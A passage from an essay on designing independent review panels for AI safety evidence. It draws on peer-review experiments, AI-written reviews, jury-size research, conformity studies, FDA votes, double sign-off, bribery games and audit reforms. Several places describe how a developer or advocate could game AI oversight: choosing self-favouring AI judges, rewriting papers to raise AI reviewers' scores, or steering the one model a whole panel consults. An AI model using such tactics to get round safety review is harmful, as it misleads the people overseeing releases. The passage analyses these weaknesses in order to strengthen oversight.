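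An advocate can also influence the outcome by selecting the panel. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family. A developer who chose the judges could therefore improve its model's results without changing the evidence or persuading anyone.

### What these tasks leave out

Judging safety evidence is very different from deciding whether one sentence implies another, which takes a person seconds and has three possible answers. A safety reviewer may have to read hundreds of pages, question whether a test measured the right thing, and notice a danger that nobody listed as an option. Even years later, there is often no known correct answer to check the reviewer's judgment against.

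Kohli acknowledges that correlations may differ on open-ended work. They could be lower for safety evidence, since panel members can examine different parts of it and find different problems. They could be higher if every member depends on the developer's summary. The figure of 2.18 therefore shouldn't be used directly in calculations about a safety panel. But it shows that a panel can look diverse but supply little independent information, which is a good reason to measure a safety panel's errors before relying on the number of members.

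### Two committees, the same papers

Reviewing a research paper is closer to judging safety evidence, because experts read a long technical argument and decide whether it holds up. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, have twice sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees, each with several reviewers and a chair. Neither committee saw the other's decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment in 2014, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report on the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

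| Year | Papers | Committees disagreed | Expected from random decisions | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 25.9% | 37.5% | about half |
| 2021 | 882 | 23.0% | 35.1% | 50.6% |

Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. If close calls count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0 per cent. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that already liked their paper, which may have affected the results. But in 24 cases each committee was unanimous, and the two reached opposite decisions. In other cases one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

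A smaller result from 2021 is probably the most relevant to safety. Reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only 3 were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about what reviewers should flag. A safety panel with vague instructions could have the same problem.

Inconsistent panels can still be independent. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that fellow reviewers didn't share. Nobody can convert this into an effective number of votes, because there is no answer key for which papers deserved acceptance. Agreement wouldn't prove competence either, since, as they point out, two committees that judged papers by the number of references would be consistent but wrong.

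Cortes and Lawrence's follow-up on the 2014 papers is somewhat encouraging for panels whose main job is to stop bad proposals. Reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to later citations among accepted papers, but rejected papers with lower scores were later cited less. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence more than soundness, so this is only indirect evidence that reviewers catch serious errors.

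Inconsistent panels become dangerous if a developer can try again. In 2021, when one committee rejected a paper, the other accepted it 14.9 per cent of the time. If safety panels were equally inconsistent, a developer who could take the same evidence to a new panel after each refusal would eventually have a good chance of approval. Larger panels might help, but Wang, Spinde and colleagues (*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, 2026) note that existing studies don't establish how many reviewers would make decisions stable. They propose that a second evaluator check the evidence behind any important judgment before that judgment can influence the decision.

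### Reviews written with AI

Reviewers at AI conferences have begun to raise more of the same points. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list the problems in each review and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, a large AI conference, average overlap rose from 12.0 per cent in the reviews for 2026 to 21.3 per cent in those for 2027. Reviews listed about as many problems as before, and a third review still added 5.46 new ones to the first two, about a ninth fewer than the 6.12 it added a year earlier.

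AI use probably explains part of the rise. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when detection software flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. Similar wording doesn't seem to be the main reason, since having an AI rewrite human reviews without changing their content raised overlap by less than one percentage point. But Gusev doesn't show that AI caused the difference. The software flagged 39.5 per cent of human reviews that an AI had only polished, and overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8 to 14.5 per cent. Some overlap may be a good sign, because two careful reviewers should both notice a fatal error.

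Reviews written by AI systems resemble each other much more than reviews written by humans do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which covers papers from Nature journals, two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two humans. Replacing one human on a panel with an AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms. A single AI reviewer can therefore contribute new criticisms, but a second one adds fewer.

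AI reviewers' scores are also correlated. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. The scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. When an AI rewrote the papers without improving the science, the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. An advocate could use the same method on every AI reviewer at once.

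People who use AI for part of a review may come to share its blind spots. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) found that AI-assisted reviews mention originality less often. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that such reviews give middling scores more often and higher scores on average. Both papers compare reviewers who chose to use AI with reviewers who didn't, so they can't show that AI changed anyone's opinion.

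A third conference, ICML, tested rules on AI use in a large randomised trial. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, assigned some willing reviewers to a complete ban on AI and others to a policy that allowed it for understanding papers and polishing text. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or on which papers were accepted. But 22.5 per cent of the banned reviewers who answered a later survey admitted using AI anyway. Detection software classed 48 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 per cent under the looser policy. Because apparent AI use differed by only 13 percentage points, the trial could easily have missed an effect of AI itself. It also didn't measure whether reviewers raised the same problems.

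Independent human reviewers can also all miss the same flaw. The ICML paper cites an earlier experiment at an AI conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately planted flaw, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws. At that rate, a panel of three independent reviewers would catch the flaw about 4 per cent of the time. Sharing a model that could detect it would make the reviewers less independent, but the improved detection would be well worth it.

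### Whether they are still separate votes

No study here measures how correlated human reviewers' votes become when they all consult the same model, so what follows is an inference. People often defer to a model when it is wrong, and those who defer to the same model will tend to be wrong about the same cases. Reviewers probably keep some of their independence, and how much depends on how heavily they rely on the model.

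Suppose five reviewers consult the same model, and that the model and each reviewer working alone would wrongly approve 20 per cent of unsafe systems. Each reviewer adopts the model's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently. Each still wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe systems, so testing reviewers individually would not reveal a change. But the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is now 0.25, which reduces the five votes to 2.5 effective votes. The chance that a majority approves an unsafe system rises to 14 per cent, from 6 per cent if all five judged independently. There would be four effective votes if reviewers adopted the model's answer a quarter of the time, and barely more than one if they adopted it nine times in ten.

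A sufficiently good model would make up for this loss. If it wrongly approved only 5 per cent of unsafe systems, the majority's risk of doing the same would be about 4 per cent, lower than if nobody had consulted it. The ICLR figures also suggest that human reviews have kept most of their variety despite widespread AI use. But conference reviewers can choose different models, and many use them only to polish their writing. Members of a company's safety panel may all use the company's own model, possibly to judge a closely related one.

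Consulting the same model is most dangerous when someone can influence its answer. Suppose an advocate gets the model in this example to approve a particular unsafe system. Each reviewer then approves the system with probability 0.6. The probability that a majority approves it is 0.68, compared with 0.06 if nobody had consulted the model, because the advocate mainly has to persuade one model instead of three people. If two of the five reviewers worked without the model, the probability of majority approval would fall to 0.38.

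## Evidence from juries, expert committees and double sign-off

Conference reviewers mostly work alone, but jurors have to talk until they agree, so each juror faces pressure from the other jurors as well as the lawyers. American courts use juries of different sizes, so researchers have fifty years of data on what changes when a panel shrinks.

### Six jurors, but not five

In *Williams v. Florida* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the robbery conviction of a man tried by a six-person jury. English and American courts had used twelve jurors for centuries, but the Court called that number a historical accident. The Court said a jury had to be large enough to deliberate properly, resist outside intimidation and represent a cross-section of the community. It saw little reason to think that six people would do any of this worse than twelve.

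The Court also said in *Williams* that the few experiments on jury size had found "no discernible difference" in results. Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, checked the six sources the Court cited and found no experiments in them. One source was a judge's impression of trials with five jurors. Another reported the views of a court clerk and three lawyers in Massachusetts, and a third summarised that report. The rest were a repeated speculation, an announcement of a future study and an article about saving money. They wrote the brief to get *Williams* overturned, but this part of their case is easy to check.

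Eight years later, in *Ballew v. Georgia* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether five jurors were enough. A five-person jury in Atlanta had deliberated for 38 minutes before convicting a cinema manager of showing an obscene film. All nine justices agreed that five was too few. Justice Blackmun's opinion reviewed a good deal of new research suggesting that smaller groups remember less of the evidence and are less likely to overcome their members' biases.

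But nearly all of this research compared juries of six with juries of twelve. *Jury Size and Verdict Consistency* points out that no available study distinguished five from six. Blackmun had therefore collected good reasons to doubt juries of six, and then reaffirmed that six was acceptable. *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury* (Smith and Saks, 2008) quotes a memo in which Blackmun's clerk called the assumptions of *Williams* "probably erroneous". Blackmun didn't want to overturn a precedent, but worried that the next cases would be about juries of four, three and two. Justice Powell disliked the reliance on statistics and wrote only that "a line has to be drawn somewhere".

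Anyone setting the size of an AI safety panel will have the same difficulty, because research can show that larger groups do some things better without showing how large a panel should be.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court took up *Kian v. Florida* (2026), the case of a chiropractor convicted of practising with a suspended licence, to reconsider whether people charged with serious crimes have a right to twelve jurors. Forty-four states already guarantee twelve in serious cases.

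### What twelve people do better

Saks and Marti (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Jury Size*, combined 17 studies comparing six-person juries with twelve-person juries. The studies covered 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Nine looked at real juries and eight at mock juries, in which volunteers decide a staged case.

| Outcome | Juries of twelve, compared with six | Strength of the evidence |
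|---|---|---|
| Includes someone from a minority group | More often | The strongest result, with no study against it |
| Length of deliberation | 44 minutes longer in real trials | All but one study agree |
| Memory of the evidence | More accurate | Only two studies |
| Hung juries | More common | 11 of 15 studies agree |
| Consistent verdicts | Slightly more consistent | Could be chance |

The last row matters most for oversight, but its evidence is the weakest. Researchers rarely know whether a defendant was guilty, so Saks and Marti couldn't measure accuracy. Instead, they measured how often juries of each size reached the verdict that most juries reached in the same mock trial, so juries of a given size could do well on this measure and still be consistently wrong.

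Larger juries deliberate better in several ways, but nobody has shown that they reach better verdicts. One reason may be that the evidence in most trials clearly favours one side. *Does Jury Size Matter?* (Waters, 2004) describes a calculation by the legal scholar Richard Lempert that, for that reason, juries of different sizes could be expected to disagree in at most 14 per cent of cases. A study of ordinary trials would therefore need to be large to detect a difference. A company that compared two sizes of safety panel on routine releases would have the same problem, and would learn more from deliberately difficult cases.

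Damages awards are easier to compare than verdicts because they vary by amount. Smith and Saks report a later experiment in which Horowitz and Bordens showed 567 people a civil trial on video. Juries of six varied more than juries of twelve in the punitive damages they awarded, remembered less of the relevant evidence and relied more on irrelevant material. Juries of twelve are less likely to make a very high or very low award because one extreme member makes up a smaller part of the group.

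Sampling mostly explains the result on minority groups. If a group makes up 10 per cent of the population, 72 per cent of randomly chosen juries of twelve will include at least one member, but only 47 per cent of juries of six will. The difference remains after lawyers challenge particular jurors. In 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where a quarter of the people called for jury service were Black, 28.1 per cent of juries of six had no Black member, compared with 2.1 per cent of juries of twelve.

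The same sums apply to knowledge. If one qualified reviewer in ten would recognise a certain flaw in a safety test, a random panel of six will probably miss it, while a random panel of twelve will probably include someone who spots it. A company that knows which expertise it needs can instead appoint two people who have it, which is cheaper than doubling the panel. A larger panel is more useful for catching flaws that nobody thought to recruit for.

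Larger groups also have a weakness that an advocate could exploit. Talkative members take an even larger share of the conversation in juries of twelve than in juries of six. Waters cites a Scottish experiment in which members of ten-person groups were influenced most by the dominant speaker, while members of five-person groups were influenced most by whoever they had talked with. An advocate might therefore persuade much of a large panel by winning over its main talker. Smith and Saks answer that even the most talkative juror speaks less than the other eleven together, and that dissenters get more time because everyone asks them to explain themselves.

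Jurors hear two opposing lawyers, each paid to find flaws in the other's case, whereas a company's safety panel may hear only from people who work for the company. This difference probably matters more than the size of the group. None of these studies tested whether twelve people handle a one-sided presentation better than six.

### The difference one ally makes

The Court in *Williams* also thought that a lone dissenter on a jury of six would be no worse off than two dissenters on a jury of twelve, since the majority outnumbers the minority five to one in both cases. It cited research by the psychologist Solomon Asch, who had found nearly the opposite.

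In Asch's experiments in the 1950s, groups of about eight people looked at a line and said aloud which of three others had the same length. All but one person in each group were working for Asch, and on 12 of 18 rounds these accomplices all gave the same wrong answer before the real participant spoke. People who did the task alone almost never made a mistake, but participants who faced a unanimous majority gave the wrong answer about 37 per cent of the time. Around a quarter of them never went along with the majority.

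Asch then varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect. Participants made errors about 14 per cent of the time against two opponents and about 32 per cent against three, and adding more made little further difference. When one accomplice gave the right answer, participants made only about a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. A partner who gave a different wrong answer also made participants more independent. If an accomplice who had been giving the right answer later joined the majority, the errors came back.

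In Asch's conformity experiments, unanimity mattered much more than group size. Smith and Saks note that three people who all agreed swayed subjects far more than eight with one dissenter among them. Kalven and Zeisel's study of real juries, which the Court also cited, concluded that jurors who held out to the end seemed to need allies at the start.

Franzen and Mader repeated the line experiment in Switzerland with 210 participants and found the same basic effect, in results published in 2023. Participants gave the wrong answer 33 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent when they earned money for being right. The researchers also found conformity on political statements, where no answer was obviously wrong.

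Judging the length of lines among strangers is very different from judging a safety report. A reviewer has expertise, a reputation and reasons to offer, which should make it easier to hold out against a majority. But safety evidence is much less clear than the length of a line, and a reviewer has to keep working with the people in the majority. Asch's percentages shouldn't be used as estimates for such a panel, but there is little reason to think that an ally would stop helping.

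On a small panel, a reviewer with doubts is often the only one who has them. Suppose each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of seriously doubting a particular release, independently of the others.

| Panel size | Nobody has doubts | One member does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 41% | 26% |
| 9 | 13% | 30% | 56% |
| 12 | 7% | 21% | 73% |

On a panel of five, the most common outcome is one doubter facing four colleagues, which is more than enough to produce the full pressure that Asch observed. Reviewers who share a briefing are more likely to all have doubts or all have none, so real panels would differ from the table.

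This makes a unanimity rule weaker protection than it seems. An advocate who faces two doubters may need to persuade only one, because the other may then give way without hearing a new argument. A company that wants a sceptic on its panel should probably appoint two.

Much of the conformity Asch observed also came from pressure rather than persuasion. Participants who could write their answers privately conformed much less, so many of those who gave in aloud must have known the right answer. Asking reviewers to write down a verdict and their reasons before any discussion would apply this finding. It would take little effort and leave a record of who changed their mind.

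### How drug experts vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether a new drug is safe and effective enough to approve, and usually follows their advice. Members used to vote aloud, one after another. In 2007 the agency switched to simultaneous voting. Each member's vote is then read into the record, and members explain their reasons.

Voting in turn can waste information even when nobody feels any pressure. Suppose half of all drugs deserve approval and each of nine members reads the evidence correctly 70 per cent of the time. The first two vote yes. Even if the third reads the evidence as unfavourable, the two earlier votes still leave the odds at seven to three that the drug is good, so the sensible vote is yes. Every later member is in the same position, so the vote is unanimous but reflects only the first two members' judgments.

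With these numbers, 9 per cent of bad drugs would get a unanimous yes, because the first two members would both misread the evidence that often. If all nine voted at once, they would unanimously approve about one bad drug in 50,000. The risk of a majority approving a bad drug would fall much less, from 16 to 10 per cent. Simultaneous voting improves the decision somewhat, but its greater benefit is that a lopsided vote shows that most members independently reached the same view.

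The economists Newham and Midjord fitted a statistical model to the FDA's voting records and concluded that committee members had followed earlier votes under the old procedure. A simple comparison of votes before and after 2007 is harder to interpret, because Congress tightened the rules on members' financial conflicts that same year and the committees were considering different drugs. Simultaneous voting also doesn't stop members from influencing each other in the hours of discussion beforehand, or from relying on the same briefing documents.

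Genevieve Pham-Kanter's 2014 study in the *Milbank Quarterly* used voting records to estimate how each kind of financial tie changed the odds that an expert committee member would vote in favour of the sponsor, the company seeking approval. It covered 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The last column below applies the estimates to a question on which a member without ties would have an even chance of siding with the sponsor.

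| Member's financial ties | Odds of a vote for the sponsor, relative to no ties | Chance of a vote for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Sits on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure for members with ties to several companies could easily be due to chance. Perhaps their interests cancel out, since a decision that pleases one client may hurt another, or an expert with many clients may worry less about annoying one of them. The figures don't prove that money changed anyone's vote. Companies may invite experts onto their advisory boards because those experts already like the drug, and such a member would have voted yes without being paid. The member is a poor choice for a panel whether or not the money influenced the vote.

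An outside evaluator that tests models for five AI developers may therefore be safer than one that depends on a single developer, even though both have financial ties to the industry. A rule that bans all ties treats them alike, and might exclude most of the people who understand the systems. But the comparison with drug committees holds only if the clients have competing interests. If all five developers want lenient testing, the evaluator's ties give it no reason to be strict. Drug committee members are also part-time advisers with careers elsewhere, while an evaluation company may need its next contract to survive.

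### When two people must approve

Banks, armies and software companies often require two people to approve a risky action, which makes the pair a panel of two that must be unanimous. If each person has a 30 per cent chance of giving way and they decide independently, the chance that both give way is 9 per cent.

Laboratory experiments on bribery give reason to doubt the second part of that assumption. Jan Schikora tested the rule at the University of Munich in 2011, in a game where an official could accept a bribe in return for a decision that harmed other people. Some officials decided alone, and others decided in pairs who could exchange messages first and had to agree. The pairs acted corruptly more often than the individuals. Their messages suggested that arguments for taking the bribe tended to prevail.

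In a 2015 experiment on cheating by Weisel and Shalvi, one player rolled a die in private and reported the number to a second player, who then rolled another die and reported that. Both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would have matched about 17 per cent of the time, but these pairs reported a match about 82 per cent of the time. Cheating was most common when both players gained equally and fell when either had less to gain.

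Sharing a decision can make a bad choice easier. Someone who would feel greedy taking a bribe alone can think of it as helping a partner. People feel less guilty when they share the blame, and a colleague's willingness makes the act seem more normal. Sharing a decision can also make people careless, because the first person to sign expects the second to catch any mistake, and the second assumes the first has already checked.

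These experiments may make the rule look worse than it is. In real life a briber has to approach two people, pay both and trust both to keep quiet, and each approach is a chance to get caught. Most of this is missing when an experiment presents the offer to both officials, and the participants also had no careers to lose.

The evidence is more favourable for honest mistakes. In a 2018 trial by Douglass and colleagues, nurses prepared medicines in a simulated emergency that contained planted errors. Only 9 per cent of those checking alone noticed a wrong dose, compared with 33 per cent of those who double-checked with a colleague. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. The trial was small, its estimates are very uncertain, and most pairs still missed the wrong dose. The nurses also gained nothing by letting an error through, unlike the pairs in the bribery and dice games,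 where both members profited from saying yes.

The choice of the second approver therefore matters more than the number of signatures. Two developers who share a deadline are like the dice players, because both benefit from approving their AI agent's changes. A second approver from another team, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, is more like the nurses. Rotating the pairs may also help. In a 2004 bribery experiment, Klaus Abbink matched bribers with a new official every round and found that bribes and harmful decisions fell, as Tirole's theory of side deals would predict.

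Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires double sign-off for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares a face on a security camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The EU or a member state can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers two checks disproportionate. These areas include some of the cases where a false match would do most harm. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027.

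The two checks need to be separate because a second person who sees the first one's signature may simply agree. But even two people who never speak can make the same mistake, since the software is designed to find the most similar face in the database. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 1 per cent. But if half of each checker's mistakes involve lookalikes who would fool anyone, both will confirm a little over 5 per cent. A third checker would hardly reduce that figure, but a different kind of evidence, such as proof that the person was in another city, could expose the lookalikes.

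## Field studies of auditors: who chooses, who pays, who rotates

An auditor checks what a company reports about itself, so that investors and regulators don't have to take the company's word for it. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and a strict auditor may lose the client. Researchers find it hard to tell how much this matters, because they seldom know what an honest report would have contained. They could find out in one trial in western India, where a second team repeated the auditors' measurements.

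### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants likely to cause heavy pollution. An audit firm visited each plant in three seasons, sampled its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state's Pollution Control Board. The system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and they could lose their certification for filing false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

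The plants still chose and paid their auditors, and everyone involved thought the results were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors probably reported measurements they hadn't taken.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one.

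In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. Every auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated the measurements after a randomly chosen fifth of the visits, typically ten days later and without warning. An auditor who invented the readings on ten visits therefore had only about a one-in-nine chance of never being checked.

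In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The repeat measurements showed that audits under the old system were very inaccurate. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Auditors who made up readings apparently preferred ones low enough to pass but not suspiciously low.

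Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reforms cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some cheating probably continued, because soot and dust readings just below the limit were still much more common in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements.

Some firms, including 15 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a reformed plant than at a plant under the old system, so the change didn't simply come from more honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The same people could evidently do honest work when it didn't lose them a client.

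Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

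The size of the fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They thought those readings were genuine because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

### Which part of the package worked

Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. There were too few plants to test the parts separately, but some results offer clues.

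The evidence is best for the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. When the bonus began, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The plants are unlikely to have become dirtier just then, so the auditors had probably become more honest. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. The rest of the package must also have had some effect, because auditors were already reporting higher readings at reformed plants before the bonus.

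Repeat measurements may also have improved reporting on their own. Near the end of the trial, the colleges began checking some plants in the old system, where auditors didn't expect it. Audit firms with a recently checked client then reported more accurately at other plants in the old system. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Higher pay alone probably wouldn't have been enough. An auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant to take real ones, but in the second year the best auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst. On those figures, a purely selfish auditor would still have cheated unless they feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. Higher pay makes that loss larger, but it deters cheating only if someone might catch them.

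The case for random assignment and central payment rests only on reasoning. A fixed fee does little good if the plant can still pick a lenient firm, and random assignment does little good if the auditor can take a bribe and nobody repeats the measurements. The researchers therefore think the parts depend on one another, which is plausible. If so, a company that adopts a quarter of the package shouldn't expect a quarter of the benefit.

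Rotation didn't prevent widespread false reporting under the old system, which limited auditors to three years with the same plant. A plant that had to give up a lenient auditor could hire another, and every audit firm that wanted work had a reason to be lenient.

More inspections didn't clearly help either. In a second part of the trial, retired staff of the regulator roughly doubled government inspections at randomly chosen plants, from two to four a year. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013) reports preliminary results showing that these plants received more citations for violations but didn't pollute significantly less. The estimated fall in pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible. The researchers suggest that an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

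The audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth roughly $7,300, though the benefit estimate depends on uncertain figures for the harm from pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and with more time the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### A new partner or a new firm

Rotation has a longer record in financial auditing. Some rules require a new audit partner (the senior accountant who leads the work and signs the report) after a fixed number of years but let the firm stay, while others require a new firm. The European Union requires both, limiting partners to seven years and firms to ten, although governments may allow a firm up to 20 years if the company puts the contract out to tender. The United States and Australia limit partners to five years.

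Both rules replace an auditor who knows the client with one who can take a fresh look. The new auditor has no earlier judgments to defend, and managers can't predict which parts of the accounts the newcomer will examine. But American partners told interviewers that they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully, according to the review of earlier research in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025).

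Rotation may improve an audit even before the new partner arrives. The same review describes a study by Lennox, Wu and Zhang of Chinese companies, in which auditors made more corrections to the accounts in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the successor's first year. Departing partners may not have wanted their successors to find their mistakes.

Large firms reduce the loss of knowledge by having the new partner shadow the old one. This could also make the new partner see the audit less freshly, since they learn what to worry about from the person they are replacing.

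Changing the audit firm seems to change what auditors look at much more than changing the partner does. Federsel, in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (2024), compared the "key audit matters" in 6,103 annual reports by companies in 29 European countries. Key audit matters are the issues the auditor considered most significant, such as the value of a recently acquired business. In years without rotation, 19 per cent of these issues were new, compared with 22 per cent after a change of partner and 37 per cent after a change of firm.

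After a change of firm, the average report listed 1.03 new issues and dropped 1.12 old ones. The new auditors may have noticed neglected problems, or they may have stopped watching problems that still mattered. Federsel's measure shows that they looked in different places, but it doesn't show that they found more errors.

The Australian results also favour changing the firm, though the benefit is delayed. Biswas and colleagues studied 25,756 company-years from 2004 to 2023. They measured quality through accruals, the parts of reported profit that don't match cash received or paid that year, such as a sale the customer hasn't paid for. Accruals involve estimates, which managers can get wrong or manipulate, so the researchers treated unusually large ones as a sign of poor reporting.

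Audit quality didn't change after compulsory partner rotation. It did improve after a change of firm, but only from the second year. Only 23 per cent of partner changes within firms happened because the partner had reached the five-year limit, so the rule affected fewer audits than one might expect. Changes of firm weren't random, however. A company may replace its auditor and its finance director at the same time, and the new director could be the reason the accounts improve.

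An Italian study came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2021), in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*, studied rules that required rotation of both audit partners and audit firms. They found that changing the partner seemed to improve audit quality and that changing the firm added nothing. They judged quality by several measures based on reported earnings and by how investors viewed those earnings. They also warn that partner rotation might work only because firm rotation is required too.

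| Study | Sign of audit quality | After a new partner | After a new firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federsel, 29 European countries | New issues in the auditor's report | Slightly more | Many more |
| Biswas and colleagues, Australia | Smaller accruals | No change after compulsory rotation | Better from the second year |
| Horton and colleagues, Italy | Earnings measures and market views | Better | No added benefit |

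An examination of Dutch listed companies' reports for 2012 to 2016 found that errors were more likely in a new audit firm's first year. Audit firms had offered discounts to win large, prestigious clients, which may have worsened the problem by leaving less money for the work. Even so, a survey found broad support for compulsory firm rotation, including among auditors.

These studies disagree partly because none of their measures is very good. To measure an auditor's quality directly, researchers would need to know about every serious error in the accounts, including those nobody found. Accruals depend on the company's business and its managers' honesty as well as on the auditor, so a fast-growing company can have large accruals and honest books.

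Counting corrections to published accounts has a different problem, because more corrections after a rotation could mean that the new auditor is finding old mistakes or making new ones. American studies in the review by Biswas and colleagues support each possibility. The researchers in Gujarat avoided most of this problem by measuring the pollution again.

### When the replacement is also about to leave

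Two sensible rotation rules can work badly together. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven. If the first partner stays for all seven, the firm has only two years left, so the next partner has little reason to spend months learning about the client. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (Mazza, Azzali and colleagues, 2026) found lower audit quality among clients whose partner had the shorter period.

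They expected this because a partner on a short stay gains less from learning about the client, the previous partner may not pass on enough knowledge, and the next partner provides too little of a check. The last problem may be especially relevant here, since no colleague will inherit the file if the partner's firm is also leaving. But partners with short stays often arrive late in the firm's stay, so the firm's long relationship with the client could also lower quality.

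Organisations can reduce this problem by setting the limits for audit firms and partners together. If a firm can serve for nine years, two partners could serve in turn for four or five years each. An AI company that rotated its internal reviewers every two years and its outside evaluator every three would benefit from checking how often someone started a job that was about to end.

### Rotating officials and inspectors

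Financial auditors may rotate to bring a fresh view, but governments also rotate officials to prevent bribery. Germany's federal government adopted this policy in 1998 for sensitive areas of its administration. Because real bribes are hard to count, Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory bribery experiment, published in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

The earlier version, *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999), explains the game in detail. In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a company could offer money to another playing an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. If the official accepted, the payment was tripled, and both players faced a 0.3 per cent chance of losing all their earnings. The official then made one of two decisions. The harmful one earned the company an extra 20 units, but cost the official 6 and each of the 16 other players 3.

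| | Same pair throughout | New random pair each round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 units | 1.65 units |
| Rounds with a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |

Rotation reduced harmful decisions by two thirds, because companies offered less and officials who received an offer were less likely to return the favour.

Later experiments mostly support this, though rotation doesn't always discourage bribe offers. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) found that officials in both countries returned fewer favours to strangers. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020), officials had committed themselves to returning bribes. Just as many companies offered bribes with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer.

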